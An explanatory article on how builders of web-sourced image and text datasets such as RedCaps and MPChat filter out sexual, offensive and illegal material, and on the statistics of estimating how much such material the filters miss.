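# Layered filtering of sexual and offensive material in web-sourced image and text training data, and how much it misses

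## What is layered filtering, and what should it remove?

Layered filtering cleans a large collection of images and text before anyone trains a model on it. The builder of the collection runs the data through several filters in turn and drops any item that fails one of them. Each filter takes little compute and checks a different clue. Builders use the method mostly on data from the public web, which contains holiday photographs but also pornography, insults and, more rarely, images that are illegal to possess.

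Many of these collections are multimodal datasets, which pair images with text, such as a photograph with its caption or a conversation with the picture that started it. Models that describe pictures, or generate them from a written prompt, need a great many such pairs to learn from. Paying people to write captions is expensive, and the web already holds billions of pictures with some words attached. One dataset built this way is *RedCaps*, which contains 12 million captioned pictures from the discussion site Reddit. Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021), who introduced it, note that builders go to the web for more data than people can annotate or verify by hand, so they cannot fully control what they collect.

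Ahn, Song and colleagues (2023) checked all 153,000 images in *MPCHAT*, a dataset of Reddit conversations with pictures, by hand before release. At two seconds per image, that would take one reviewer about 85 hours. Twelve million images would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, and two seconds is probably too low an estimate. For a different and harder task, judging whether a reply fits what its writer had posted before, Ahn and colleagues allowed 15 seconds per judgement, paid $0.07 for each, and collected three per item. At that price, three judgements on each of 12 million images would cost about $2.5 million. NIST, the US standards institute, also warned in 2024 that human labels can be biased or subjective, and that vetting abusive images harms the mental health of the people who do it.

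### Three kinds of harmful material

"Unsafe" or "NSFW" content includes several kinds of material, though builders often speak of removing it as if it were one. NSFW stands for "not safe for work" and usually refers to nudity and pornography, and sometimes gore. Researchers use the term much more broadly. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) sorts NSFW images into seven categories, including sexual content, hate, self-harm and illegal activity. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) used a classifier with nine categories of unsafe image, only two of which concerned sex or nudity. It flagged 96,000 pictures in a pool of 7.94 million, and 37.5% of those flagged were in the weapons category, which a nudity filter isn't designed to catch. A builder's claim to have removed "unsafe images" is therefore hard to interpret without a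 list of the categories filtered.

It helps to distinguish three filtering targets in web-sourced image and text data, because they differ in where the harm is and therefore in what kind of filter can detect it.

Legal sexual content is nudity and pornography that shows consenting adults. It is the easiest of the three categories for software to detect, because it is usually visible in the image itself. Whether to remove it depends on what the dataset is for, and a collection of paintings or medical photographs might reasonably keep some nudity. One reason to remove it, which NIST notes, is that an image generator could combine what it has learned from sexual images of adults with what it has learned from ordinary images of children, and so produce abusive images even if its training data contained none.

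Offensive material means insults, slurs, threats and hateful content. It may be in the words, in the image, or only in the combination of the two. For example, a photograph of an elephant and the caption "my sister-in-law at the buffet" are each harmless alone, but together they are an insult. A nudity detector isn't designed to catch this. Even for images alone, researchers tend to use separate tools. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) checks generated pictures with NudeNet for sexual content and with Q16 for a broader range of harms.

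Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a legal category as well as a visual one. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), a US appeals court ruling, gives the federal definition as the "visual depiction" of a minor "engaging in sexually explicit conduct". The US Supreme Court has allowed governments to ban even private possession at home of images that show actual children. Wholly AI-generated images are disputed, and WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) reported that the appeals court protected possession of them at home. The ruling helps dataset builders very little, because the lower court had left the charges of producing and distributing such images in place, and the appeals judges observed that generated images are now virtually indistinguishable from real ones.

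The law also limits what a builder can test. A builder can test a pornography classifier by collecting pornography and counting what the classifier misses. Doing the same with CSAM would generally be an offence, which NIST lists as an obstacle to developing and testing any safeguard against it. A general pornography filter is a poor substitute, and NIST gives the example of LAION-5B, a collection of billions of image and text pairs that still contained some CSAM after its developers tried to remove sexually explicit content.

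The usual tool for this target is hash matching. Ofcom's *File-storage and file-sharing* (2025), guidance from the UK's online safety regulator, describes a hash as a digital fingerprint that an algorithm computes from a file. A service computes the hash of each image it holds and compares it with a database of hashes from images that experts have already identified as illegal. There are two main types:

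- A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters the file even slightly, so it finds only exact copies.
- A perceptual hash stays roughly the same after compression or a change of brightness, so it also finds near copies. The price is an occasional false match between unrelated pictures.

Neither type recognises what a picture shows. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* explains that the method compares images, and that two very different photographs of the same thing will not match. Hash matching can therefore find only images that someone has found before. It also requires access to a database, which the organisation that runs it grants under contract. Its strength is that people with the expertise and authority to judge whether an image is illegal have already done so, and the dataset builder does not have to.

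Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) extends the recommendation to intimate pictures of adults that people share without the subject's consent. NIST observes that an image usually doesn't show whether its subject consented. A classifier that only looks for nudity therefore can't identify these pictures as non-consensual.

### The four layers

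RedCaps and MPChat both draw on Reddit and filter it in four layers, each using a different signal. Reddit consists of topic communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. The builders first choose subreddits by hand according to their topic, since people in a group about succulents or trains have little reason to post nudity. Next, they drop posts tagged as over-18 (adult content), which relies on the author's or a moderator's judgement of each post. An image classifier then uses the pixels of each remaining picture to score it for categories such as "porn" or "neutral". Finally, the builders remove captions or dialogues that contain any word or phrase on a fixed list, which are matched by spelling alone.

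A careful choice of communities should reduce all three kinds of unwanted material. Over-18 tags and the classifier are mainly for sexual content, and the word list is mainly for offensive language. The elephant with its caption would pass both the classifier and the word list. None of these four layers specifically identifies CSAM, so hash matching is needed as a separate step.

Two of the four layers depend on Reddit's users having already sorted and marked the material. An open crawl of the web lacks this sorting and marking. Software follows links and copies whatever pages it reaches, and the dataset builder later extracts the images and their alt-text, the HTML text that a browser shows when an image fails to load. Desai and colleagues say that alt-text is often only metadata or a generic phrase. They argue for choosing communities over filtering a crawl because quality depends on the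 source and on why people made the material.

Builders who start from a crawl have to rely more on classifiers. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, began with 2.9 billion image and text pairs, mostly from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and finished with 103.8 million. For safety, they kept images from their largest source only if they also appeared in a vetted re-release of it, then ran three classifiers and removed any image that at least one of them flagged. They chose that rule to miss as little harmful material as possible, and accepted that it would remove some harmless pictures. Most of the drop from 2.9 billion came from removing small or unattractive pictures. The safety steps removed about 2.5 million images from a pool of 121 million, roughly 2%.

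### How to measure a filter

A classifier gives each image a score, and the builder removes images that score at or above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold removes more. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) trained an image generator on a subset of LAION-5B, keeping only images with an NSFW score below 0.2, a limit it calls conservative. Over 90% of the images passed. The paper also used NudeNet, with a threshold of 0.2, to label images as unsafe. The two thresholds are not necessarily equally strict, because the scores come from different models with different scales.

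Four measures describe what a filter does at a given threshold:

- Precision is the share of removed items that were harmful.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter removed.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter removed.
- The leftover rate is the share of the finished dataset that is still harmful.

The table below calculates them for invented batches of 1,000 images. Two columns show the same batch from an open crawl, filtered at different thresholds. The last column shows a batch from a hand-picked source, run through a weak filter.

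| | Crawl, low threshold | Crawl, high threshold | Hand-picked source, weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful images at the start | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless images at the start | 980 | 980 | 998 |
| Harmful images removed | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless images removed | 162 | 5 | 9 |
| Precision | 10% (18 of 180) | 67% (10 of 15) | 10% (1 of 10) |
| Recall | 90% (18 of 20) | 50% (10 of 20) | 50% (1 of 2) |
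| False positive rate | 16.5% (162 of 980) | 0.5% (5 of 980) | 0.9% (9 of 998) |
| Leftover rate | 0.24% (2 of 820) | 1.0% (10 of 985) | 0.10% (1 of 990) |

At the low threshold, the filter catches nine out of ten harmful images, but nine out of ten of the images it removes are harmless. High recall and low precision can easily occur together when harmful images are rare, because even a modest false positive rate among the 980 harmless images produces far more wrong removals than the 18 correct ones. Raising the threshold removes fewer harmless images but misses more harmful ones. Google's teaching page *precision and recall* gives a 30-item example in which lowering the threshold increases correct detections from 7 to 9 out of 11, and false alarms from 1 to 3. Lowering a threshold never reduces recall and usually reduces precision, though not at every step.

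Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is misleading here. On the crawl batch, the low-threshold filter classifies 836 of 1,000 images correctly, while a filter that removed nothing would get 980 right.

The last column of the table is worth remembering when a builder reports a very clean dataset. The weak filter misses half the harmful images in the hand-picked batch, while the strict filter misses only a tenth of those in the crawl. Yet the hand-picked batch has less than half the crawl's leftover rate, mainly because a smaller share of its images were harmful to begin with. Even unfiltered, its rate would be 0.2%, below the 0.24% that the crawl reaches after strict filtering.

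The dependence on the source is easy to write down. Let h be the harmful share of the source, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Then:

precision = hr / (hr + (1 − h)f)

leftover rate = h(1 − r) / (1 − hr − (1 − h)f)

Recall and the false positive rate describe how the filter treats each kind of image, whereas precision and the leftover rate also depend on h. Suppose the builder moves the strict filter from the crawl to the hand-picked source, and r and f stay the same. Precision falls from 10% to about 1%, because the source has far fewer images that should be removed, and the filter still removes about as many others by mistake. The leftover rate also falls, from 0.24% to about 0.02%. The same filter therefore looks worse on precision and better on the leftover rate.

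Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. A reviewer can estimate precision by checking a sample of what the filter removed, but measuring recall requires finding the harmful images it missed, which are rare among the images it correctly kept. If 0.24% of the images left in a large dataset are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain two or three harmful images on average, and about one such sample in eleven would contain none.

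The measured rate of unsafe material left after filtering depends on who or what labels it. Friedrich and colleagues call this the contamination rate and define it as the fraction of images that a chosen labeller flags as unsafe. If a builder measures it with the same classifier and threshold used for filtering, the rate will always be zero, no matter how much the classifier missed.

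## How did RedCaps and MPChat filter their data, and what was left?

MPChat took most of its filtering scheme from RedCaps, published two years earlier. Both used the same four layers and the same kind of image classifier, but with different thresholds. RedCaps removed an image only if the classifier gave it a pornography score of 0.9 or more, while MPChat set the threshold at 0.031. MPChat was also small enough for people to look at every picture afterwards, whereas the RedCaps team could only check samples.

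### RedCaps: from 13.4 million pairs to 12 million

For RedCaps, Desai and colleagues selected 350 subreddits where people post many photographs with descriptive titles, because the titles become the captions. They avoided subreddits that were marked NSFW or that Reddit had banned or quarantined. To protect privacy, they also avoided communities devoted to pictures of people, such as selfies and celebrity photographs. This probably kept out some nudity too. Much of the dataset comes from communities about pets, plants, food and scenery, along with a few general ones. The largest general community, "pics", supplies 1.9 million of the 12 million pairs. Some subreddits have misleading names, such as "earthporn", a landscape community that supplies 262,000 pairs.

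The team downloaded these communities' image posts from 2008 to 2020. A post needed at least two net upvotes and an image on one of three hosting sites, and if it contained several images, the team took only the first. They discarded every post that its author or a moderator had marked NSFW. They also waited at least six months after a post appeared before collecting it, so that the votes would settle. According to their documentation, most moderation happens in those six months, so the wait also gave moderators time to tag or delete posts. The paper doesn't report how many posts were dropped because of their tags, so it is impossible to say how much this layer contributed.

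The team then converted the captions to lower case, removed emojis, non-Latin characters and anything in brackets, and replaced social media handles with a placeholder. This removed no pairs, leaving 13.4 million.

Three automatic filters did the rest. The team published its code as the RedCaps download tool, which lets anyone rebuild the dataset or extend it to other subreddits. The instructions list the filters in this order:

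1. The word filter removes a pair if its caption contains any entry on a public list of about 400 words and phrases.
2. The NSFW filter removes a pair if the classifier scores its image at 0.9 or more for "porn" or "hentai" (drawn pornography).
3. The face filter removes a pair if a face detector is at least 90% confident that it has found a face.

Desai and colleagues checked the two image filters for both wrongly flagged and missed images. For each filter, they looked at 5,000 randomly chosen images that it had flagged and counted how many it had flagged correctly. They then counted the faces and NSFW images remaining in a random sample of 50,000 images from the finished dataset.

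| Filter | Pairs removed | Correct among 5,000 flagged images | Misses found in 50,000 kept images | Estimated misses in 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 24,000 | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| NSFW classifier | 87,000 | 65 (1.3%) | 1 | about 240 |
| Face detector | 1.2 million | 1,615 (32%) | 79 | about 19,000 |

The face detector made more than nine-tenths of the removals, so the drop from 13.4 million to 12 million pairs was mostly for privacy and shows little about how much sexual or offensive material the team found. The classifier removed about 0.65% of the pairs and the word list about 0.2%.

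Almost all of the 87,000 images that the classifier flagged were harmless. Scaling up the 65 correct flags gives about 1,130 NSFW images among the 87,000. The one miss in the sample of 50,000 was a picture of bare buttocks with no identifiable face. The whole dataset is about 240 times the size of the sample, so the team estimated that 240 NSFW images were left.

Those images are still in circulation unless Reddit users have since deleted them. The dataset consists of links, so deleted posts drop out, and anyone can ask the team to remove a particular pair. The *Dataset Card for RedCaps* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, lists 12,011,111 pairs and 8,546 downloads in the latest month. It repeats the finding of one nude image in 50,000.

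### MPChat: a lower threshold, then a look at everything

MPChat is for training chatbots to reply consistently with a particular person's past. Ahn and colleagues gave each main speaker a "persona", a set of pictures with one sentence each, taken from that person's earlier Reddit posts. In one example, a speaker whose persona includes a photograph of a vizsla, a breed of hunting dog, asks whether the dog in another user's picture is also a vizsla.

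MPChat drew personas from 648 subreddits and conversations from 110. A post could join a persona only if the first sentence of its title had between 4 and 20 words, included "I" or "my", and met some simple grammatical rules. A model that compares images with text then removed pairs in which the sentence was unrelated to the picture. About a tenth of the downloaded posts became persona material. None of these rules is about safety, but they affect what the safety filters have to handle. A title with "I" or "my" usually comes from someone showing their own home, pet, meal or handiwork, and such pictures may well include people more often than landscapes do.

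MPChat took its conversations from comment threads under image posts, keeping up to 20 turns before the reply of interest. It set length limits for posts and comments, and dropped any conversation that took place before the speaker's persona posts.

MPChat's safety filters follow those of RedCaps closely. MPChat used only subreddits that were not NSFW and excluded posts with over-18 tags. It discarded any item whose image scored 0.031 or more for "porn" or "hentai". It also discarded any persona sentence that contained an entry on the word list of an open-source profanity filter, and any whole conversation in which even one comment did. For privacy, it used the same face detector as RedCaps, with the same threshold of 0.9, and added a licence-plate detector with a threshold of 0.5.

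Ahn and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.031. They also give no count of the images that the classifier removed, and no check of how many of those removals were correct. What they do have is a hand check of all 153,000 images that had passed the automatic filters, which covers both the persona pictures and the pictures that started the conversations. They removed 938 of them, or 0.6%:

- 580 showed licence plates.
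- 364 showed faces.
- 8 contained NSFW material.

These add up to 952, 14 more than 938, so a few images must have counted under more than one heading. The reviewers were strict about privacy, removing even partly visible faces, faces reflected in glasses, and licence plates too blurred to read. The paper doesn't define NSFW in as much detail.

| | RedCaps | MPChat |
|---|---|---|
| Subreddits | 350 | 648 for personas, 110 for conversations |
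| Posts tagged as adult | dropped | dropped |
| "Porn" or "hentai" score that removes an image | 0.9 | 0.031 |
| Text checked against a word list | captions | persona sentences and conversations |
| Face detector threshold | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Licence-plate detector | none | threshold of 0.5 |
| Images that people checked after filtering | 50,000 of 12 million | all 153,000 |
| NSFW images they found | 1 | 8 |
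| What happened next | the rest of the dataset stayed unchecked | the team removed all 8 |

The released version of MPChat should therefore contain very few NSFW images. The number depends on how careful the reviewers were, which nobody measured. If they caught nine NSFW images out of ten, about one would remain. A second reviewer, working independently on even part of the collection, would have shown how often the first one missed an image. The team says it checked the images by hand because its automatic filters could not guarantee that no NSFW images remained.

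### How many NSFW images are left in RedCaps?

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single NSFW image. It would have been zero if the sample had contained none and 480 if it had contained two. Desai and colleagues give no margin of error, but their counts are enough to calculate one.

Suppose the finished dataset contains M NSFW images. The sample took in about one image in 240, so it should contain λ = M/240 of them on average. The actual number varies by chance, and for rare items the probability of finding exactly k is very close to

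e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

A 95% interval contains the values of M that fit reasonably well with a find of one. Its upper end is the value at which a sample would contain one or none only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−λ) (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57 and M ≈ 1,340

The lower end is the value at which a sample would contain at least one only 2.5% of the time:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025 and M ≈ 6

The number of NSFW images left in RedCaps could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to about 1,340. Statisticians call an interval of this kind exact, because it comes from the probabilities of the possible counts and not from a bell-curve approximation, which works badly for such small numbers. The same calculation shows how much depends on one picture:

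| NSFW images found in 50,000 | Estimate for 12 million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 890 |
| 1 | 240 | 6 to 1,340 |
| 2 | 480 | 58 to 1,740 |

The difference between these rows could come from how a miss is defined, or from a reviewer overlooking an image, which is easy to do among 50,000 mostly dull photographs. The picture the team found shows bare buttocks, which is nudity but not necessarily pornography. The filter was meant to remove "porn" and "hentai", and under that narrower definition the sample contained no misses.

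RedCaps describes the number of remaining NSFW images as extremely low, which is accurate, since even 1,340 would be only about one in 9,000. The interval matters more to someone who needs the actual number, for example to judge whether an image generator trained on RedCaps might learn from a few NSFW pictures or from more than a thousand.

A much tighter estimate would require reviewing many more images. If the true rate is one in 50,000, reviewers would have to look at about 500,000 images to find ten, and the interval would still run from roughly half the estimate to nearly twice it. At two seconds per image, the review would take about 280 hours, compared with 28 hours for the sample the team checked. Finding a hundred would take about 2,800 hours.

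### How much did the RedCaps classifier catch?

Calculating the classifier's recall directly would mean finding every NSFW image that it missed. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes the usual way round this, in work aimed partly at lawyers who search millions of documents for evidence. An assessor takes one random sample from the items that the search selected and another from the items that it left behind, then scales up the number of relevant items in each. For RedCaps the sums are:

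NSFW images removed ≈ 87,000 × 65/5,000 ≈ 1,130

NSFW images missed ≈ 12,000,000 × 1/50,000 ≈ 240

recall ≈ 1,130 / (1,130 + 240) ≈ 82%

If the classifier missed 1,340 NSFW images instead of 240, the calculation in the last line shows that it caught 46% of them, and if it missed 6, it caught over 99%. The RedCaps checks are therefore consistent both with a classifier that misses more than half of the NSFW images and with one that misses almost none.

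The number of NSFW images among the flagged ones is also uncertain, but much less so. Based on 65 correct flags, its 95% interval is about 870 to 1,440. If it were as low as 870 and the misses as high as 1,340, recall would be about 39%, although both extremes are unlikely to occur together. Webber compares several methods that handle the two uncertainties together and recommends one that models each with a probability distribution. This method gives a recall range of about 50% to 98% for the RedCaps counts. That is a little narrower, partly because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary, but the practical conclusion is the same.

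Estimates of this kind also tend to come out too high. In Webber's example, a search found 25% of the relevant documents, but the estimated recall averages 31% when 100 documents are sampled from those the search returned and 100 from those it didn't. The bias is worst when relevant items are rare within a large unretrieved set, as NSFW images are in RedCaps. If 240 were left, a sample of 50,000 would contain none of them about 37% of the time, and the estimated recall would then be 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own system this way have a perverse incentive to take a small sample, which is less likely to include a miss. The RedCaps team instead took a large sample, checking ten times as many kept images as flagged ones.

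Another reason to think that 82% is too high for the classifier alone is that the face filter runs after the NSFW classifier in the RedCaps tool, and the team took its sample of 50,000 after both. If the classifier missed a pornographic picture that showed a face, the face filter probably removed it before the sample was taken. The figure of 240 therefore counts only images that got past both filters. If half of the images that the classifier missed showed a detectable face, it would have missed about 480, and its own recall would be 70%. Nobody has published the real proportion. This matters to anyone who uses the classifier but wants to keep pictures of people, because they won't have the face filter to remove some of what the classifier misses.

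The dataset also contained few NSFW images before the classifier ran. Adding the estimated removals to the estimated misses gives about 1,370 in some 12.1 million images, or 113 per million. The classifier reduced this to an estimated 20 per million. Because the choice of communities and the NSFW tags had already brought the rate down to about 0.01%, even a mediocre classifier would have left a very clean dataset.

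That low starting rate applies only to these 350 subreddits. The published tool can collect images from any subreddit, and users may wrongly expect the results to be as clean as RedCaps. If 1% of a community's untagged images were NSFW and the classifier again caught 82% of them, about 1,800 NSFW images per million would remain, roughly 90 times the rate estimated for RedCaps.

### Did the lower threshold leave less behind?

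After automatic filtering, RedCaps had one NSFW image in a sample of 50,000, or 20 per million. MPChat had 8 in 153,000, or about 52 per million, even though its threshold was stricter (29 times lower). Lowering the threshold on a given set of images never lets more NSFW images through, so MPChat's higher rate must have another cause.

Chance could explain the difference between the two datasets' NSFW rates. The two teams found nine NSFW images in a combined 203,000. If both datasets had the same underlying rate, the RedCaps sample would contain at most one of the nine about 31% of the time. The 95% interval for RedCaps is 0.5 to 111 per million, which includes MPChat's rate of 52.

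MPChat also draws on nearly twice as many communities as RedCaps, including several on cannabis, one on being drunk and one on painted nails, none of which RedCaps used. "Pics" supplies about 16% of RedCaps but 5% of MPChat's persona pictures. Neither paper breaks down its NSFW finds by community, so it isn't clear which mix should contain more NSFW material. MPChat's requirement that post titles contain "I" or "my" changes the mix further.

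The two datasets were also checked by different people for different purposes. RedCaps used its review to estimate a rate, while MPChat used its review to remove anything unsuitable for publication, which would encourage a reviewer to count doubtful cases as unsuitable. A picture of someone in underwear might pass one check and fail the other.

The face counts suggest how large such differences can be. Both teams used the same face detector at the same threshold, but reviewers found 79 faces per 50,000 images in RedCaps and the equivalent of 119 per 50,000 in MPChat, about 50% more. Chance is an unlikely explanation with counts this large. Some of the gap must come from the MPChat team's rule about partial faces and reflections, and some may come from the pictures themselves. Since leftover rates can differ this much at the same threshold, a difference in NSFW rates between the two datasets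 cannot be used to measure the effect of changing the threshold.

The MPChat figures alone don't establish the classifier's recall either, because recall also depends on how many NSFW images the classifier removed, which the paper doesn't report. If the classifier removed 8 NSFW images and missed 8, its recall was 50%, while if it removed 800 and missed 8, its recall was 99%. A proper test would run the classifier on a single collection and have the same reviewers look at the images that score between 0.031 and 0.9. The lower threshold would correctly remove the NSFW images in that band but would also remove the harmless ones.

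### Nobody counted the offensive text

RedCaps and MPChat both removed text that contained listed words, but neither measured how much offensive text remained. RedCaps reports 24,000 removals in the word-list row of its results and leaves the rest of the row blank, explaining in a note that the filter is deterministic because it matches strings. Such a filter detects listed words without error, but it may still have removed harmless captions or kept offensive ones.

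The most common caption length in RedCaps is five words, so a reviewer already looking at 50,000 pictures could easily have read the captions too. Even a small sample would have given readers some information, but if someone had read 3,000 random captions and found nothing offensive, the confidence interval for the whole dataset would still have extended to nearly 15,000 offensive captions.

RedCaps includes both the original caption and a cleaned version, which leaves out anything in brackets. If the word filter checks only the cleaned version, a slur in brackets would remain in the original, and anyone who trains on the original captions would be using some unfiltered text.

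For MPChat, Ahn and colleagues don't report how many conversations the word list removed or how many offensive ones got through. Their hand check covered only images. The finished dataset has 42,531 utterances averaging about 18.5 words, which one person could read in roughly 50 hours, less than the roughly 85 hours for the images. The team had already paid 65 workers to read some of the text and judge 16,327 pairings of a reply with a persona picture and its sentence. But it asked them only whether the persona supported the reply, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it, not whether anything in it was offensive.

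## What do community choice and over-18 tags keep out?

Community choice and over-18 tags, the two layers that rely on people's judgement, probably kept most NSFW material out of RedCaps before the image classifier ran. Neither the RedCaps nor the MPChat team reported how much these layers removed, so the evidence on how well they work comes mainly from studies of Reddit. Most of that evidence concerns comments rather than pictures.

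### Choosing the communities

Desai and colleagues wanted photographs with descriptive titles, so they avoided communities that mostly post memes, drawings or screenshots, and those where titles tend to be jokes or political commentary. This also helps with safety, because memes and political jokes are an obvious place to find insults like the elephant caption.

Leaving out a community also removes all of its posts, including any that nobody tagged. In *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online*, Jangra, Almahmoud and colleagues started from a third-party index of 47,184 NSFW subreddits. A dataset builder who picks a few hundred communities about birds, bread and trains never has to filter posts from those subreddits.

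Desai and colleagues also required active moderation. Singh, Baths and Shah (2024) relied on moderation too. For *Teaching Human Behavior Improves Content Understanding Abilities of VLMs*, they collected pictures, videos and comments from only two subreddits, "pics" and "videos", and gave the subreddits' strict moderation rules as one reason for the choice.

Existing moderators usually pick new ones from a subreddit's members, according to *To Act or React* (2019). Moderators can delete posts and ban users, but only in their own subreddit. Reddit's employees, known as administrators, enforce separate rules across the whole site. In 2020 administrators removed 2% of everything people added to Reddit, and moderators and their bots removed another 4%, according to The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* (2021). Those percentages cover removals for any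 reason, so they don't show how much harmful material stayed up.

### How much do moderators miss?

*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimates how much rule-breaking stays up in 97 of Reddit's most popular subreddits. The study looked for comments that broke any of eight norms shared by nearly all large subreddits. The violations included personal attacks, bigotry, misogynistic or vulgar slurs, inflammatory political claims and links to pornography.

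Most comments break none of these norms, so finding violations by reading random comments would have been slow. The researchers instead trained 97 classifiers, each to predict which comments one subreddit's moderators would remove, and flagged a comment if at least 80 predicted removal. Three trained annotators judged each comment in a sample of the flagged ones. Roughly 20% broke a norm, compared with about 1% of unflagged comments.

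The estimate combines the two groups. In one run for the "videos" subreddit, the classifiers flagged 25% of comments, which gives:

share breaking a norm ≈ 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 5.75%

The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times on resampled data to get a margin of error. (The paper puts the classifiers' recall at 0.99, which seems too high. In this example they catch 5 of every 5.75 violations, or 87%. The prevalence estimate includes the ones they miss, so it doesn't suffer.)

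Across all 97 subreddits, 6.25% of the comments still online from 2016–17 broke at least one norm (95% interval 5.36% to 7.13%). For December 2020, the figure was 4.28% (95% interval 2.50% to 6.26%). Moderators had removed only 4.9% of violating comments in the earlier period and 10.5% in the later one.

Moderators were much better at removing pornography than insults. In 2016–17 they removed 35% of comments with pornographic links but only 4% of those with misogynistic or vulgar slurs. They removed 45% of comments with pornographic links in 2020, which still left more than half online. These links were rare, though, making up less than 1% of the violations left online in 2016–17, or fewer than one comment in 1,600. Personal attacks made up about half of those violations.

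Topic made a large difference. Park and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 2016–17 data that allowed for the number of moderators per comment. Its coefficients translate into these rates, relative to general-interest subreddits:

| Topic of the subreddit | Violations per comment, relative to general-interest subreddits |
|---|---|
| Hobbies and occupations | 0.13 times |
| Discussion | 0.36 times |
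| Politics | 1.9 times |
| NSFW | 7.1 times |

This is the best evidence that choosing communities by topic works, since RedCaps mostly covers hobbies, pets, food and scenery. Subreddits with more moderators per comment also had fewer violations, which supports the preference for active moderation. Both findings are correlations, and some subreddits, particularly NSFW ones, deliberately allow vulgar comments that the study counts as violations.

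Choosing subreddits by topic or moderation still lets some norm-breaking comments through. When Park and colleagues left out the 17 subreddits about politics or NSFW material, 5.26% of the remaining comments from 2016–17 broke a norm, not far below the overall 6.25%. The "videos" subreddit, which Singh and colleagues chose partly for its strict moderation, had an estimated rate of 3.5% in December 2020, with an interval of 0.6% to 9.1%.

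These results matter more for MPChat than for RedCaps because MPChat's conversations are mostly comments. At the December 2020 average, about 1,800 of its 42,531 utterances would break a norm. At 1%, close to the lowest rates among large subreddits, about 430 would. The word list would have removed some of these.

Moderators probably catch a larger share of bad picture posts than of bad comments, because a post sits at the top of its page, where more people see it and can report it. No study seems to have repeated the measurement for images.

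Votes are a weak substitute for moderation. Comments that broke a norm in 2020 had an average score of 6, compared with 12 for comments in general. If the same is true of picture posts, RedCaps's minimum of two net upvotes would let most of the offensive ones through.

### Communities that Reddit bans later

RedCaps left out banned and quarantined subreddits, but this filter only excludes communities that Reddit has already acted against. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) explains that a quarantine hides a community from search results and the front page and warns visitors before they enter, while a ban closes the community and removes all its earlier posts.

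The training data for GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in February 2019, shows how much the date matters. OpenAI collected about 8 million documents by following links posted on Reddit, and used a blocklist to exclude sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues (2020) checked how many of these documents were linked from subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined by the time of their study.

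GPT-2's training documents came without their web addresses, so where they had been shared couldn't be checked directly. But about 2.3 million of them, or 29%, also appear in an open imitation of the collection, for which the addresses are known. People had shared at least 63,000 of these, or 2.7%, on banned or quarantined subreddits. If the rest of GPT-2's training data was similar, the total would be about 220,000.

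Desai and colleagues contrast the 63,000 documents with their own careful selection. The comparison is fair but limited, because the documents are web pages that members linked to, not posts they wrote, and some were probably ordinary news articles. As a group, they still scored substantially higher on an automatic measure of toxicity than documents from other subreddits.

At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had appeared on r/The_Donald, a large subreddit for Donald Trump's supporters. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) records that Reddit quarantined the subreddit in June 2019 and banned it in June 2020, both after GPT-2's release. Excluding every subreddit that was quarantined or banned in early 2019 would therefore not have removed these documents, which make up most of the 63,000. OpenAI could still have added the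 subreddit to its blocklist on its own judgment, as it did with others.

Gehman and colleagues also found that 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents scored as toxic, despite OpenAI's blocklist, compared with 2.1% of the open imitation. This suggests that a list of bad communities is a much weaker safeguard than a list of good ones, because a blocklist lets in anything it doesn't name, whereas RedCaps drew only on 350 chosen subreddits. The comparison doesn't show that the blocklist made things worse, since the two collections cover different periods.

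RedCaps chose its communities around 2021 for posts going back to 2008, so it could also take account of more than a decade of Reddit's bans. A dataset of last month's posts would lack that hindsight.

### What the over-18 tag covers

Reddit's over-18 tag, "NSFW", can apply to a post, a whole community or a user's profile. Authors and moderators can tag posts, and Reddit's staff may add missing tags where appropriate, according to the company's 2024 filing under a California transparency law.

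The site's rules require people to label some kinds of material and forbid others altogether:

| Material | Reddit's rule |
|---|---|
| Sexually explicit content involving consenting adults | label it |
| Graphic content, such as gore | label it |
| Offensive content | label it |
| Harassment, threats of violence, and hate based on identity | forbidden |
| Intimate pictures shared without consent | forbidden |
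| Sexual content involving minors | forbidden |

For anything in the bottom half of the table, a builder mostly depends on someone having removed the post. A hateful but non-sexual caption should already be gone, and if it isn't, it may well have no tag. Reddit lists "offensive" content among the things to label, but its rule doesn't define the boundary between offensive and hateful, and an author who means to insult people has little reason to add a warning.

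The tag also doesn't show why a post was marked. The post may contain pornography, a surgical photograph or footage of a battle. Dropping every tagged post therefore removes some non-sexual material, and a dataset builder who wants to keep medical pictures can't use the tag to find them.

### How accurate are the tags?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of NSFW posts on Reddit lack the tag. *Investigating the phenomenon of NSFW posts in Reddit*, by Corradini, Nocera and colleagues, compares NSFW posts with other posts but doesn't measure how many are untagged. Dataset papers also help little. Singh and colleagues cut their images from 1.4 million to 876,000 by dropping NSFW posts, bot posts, deleted posts and duplicates, but they don't report how many they dropped for each reason.

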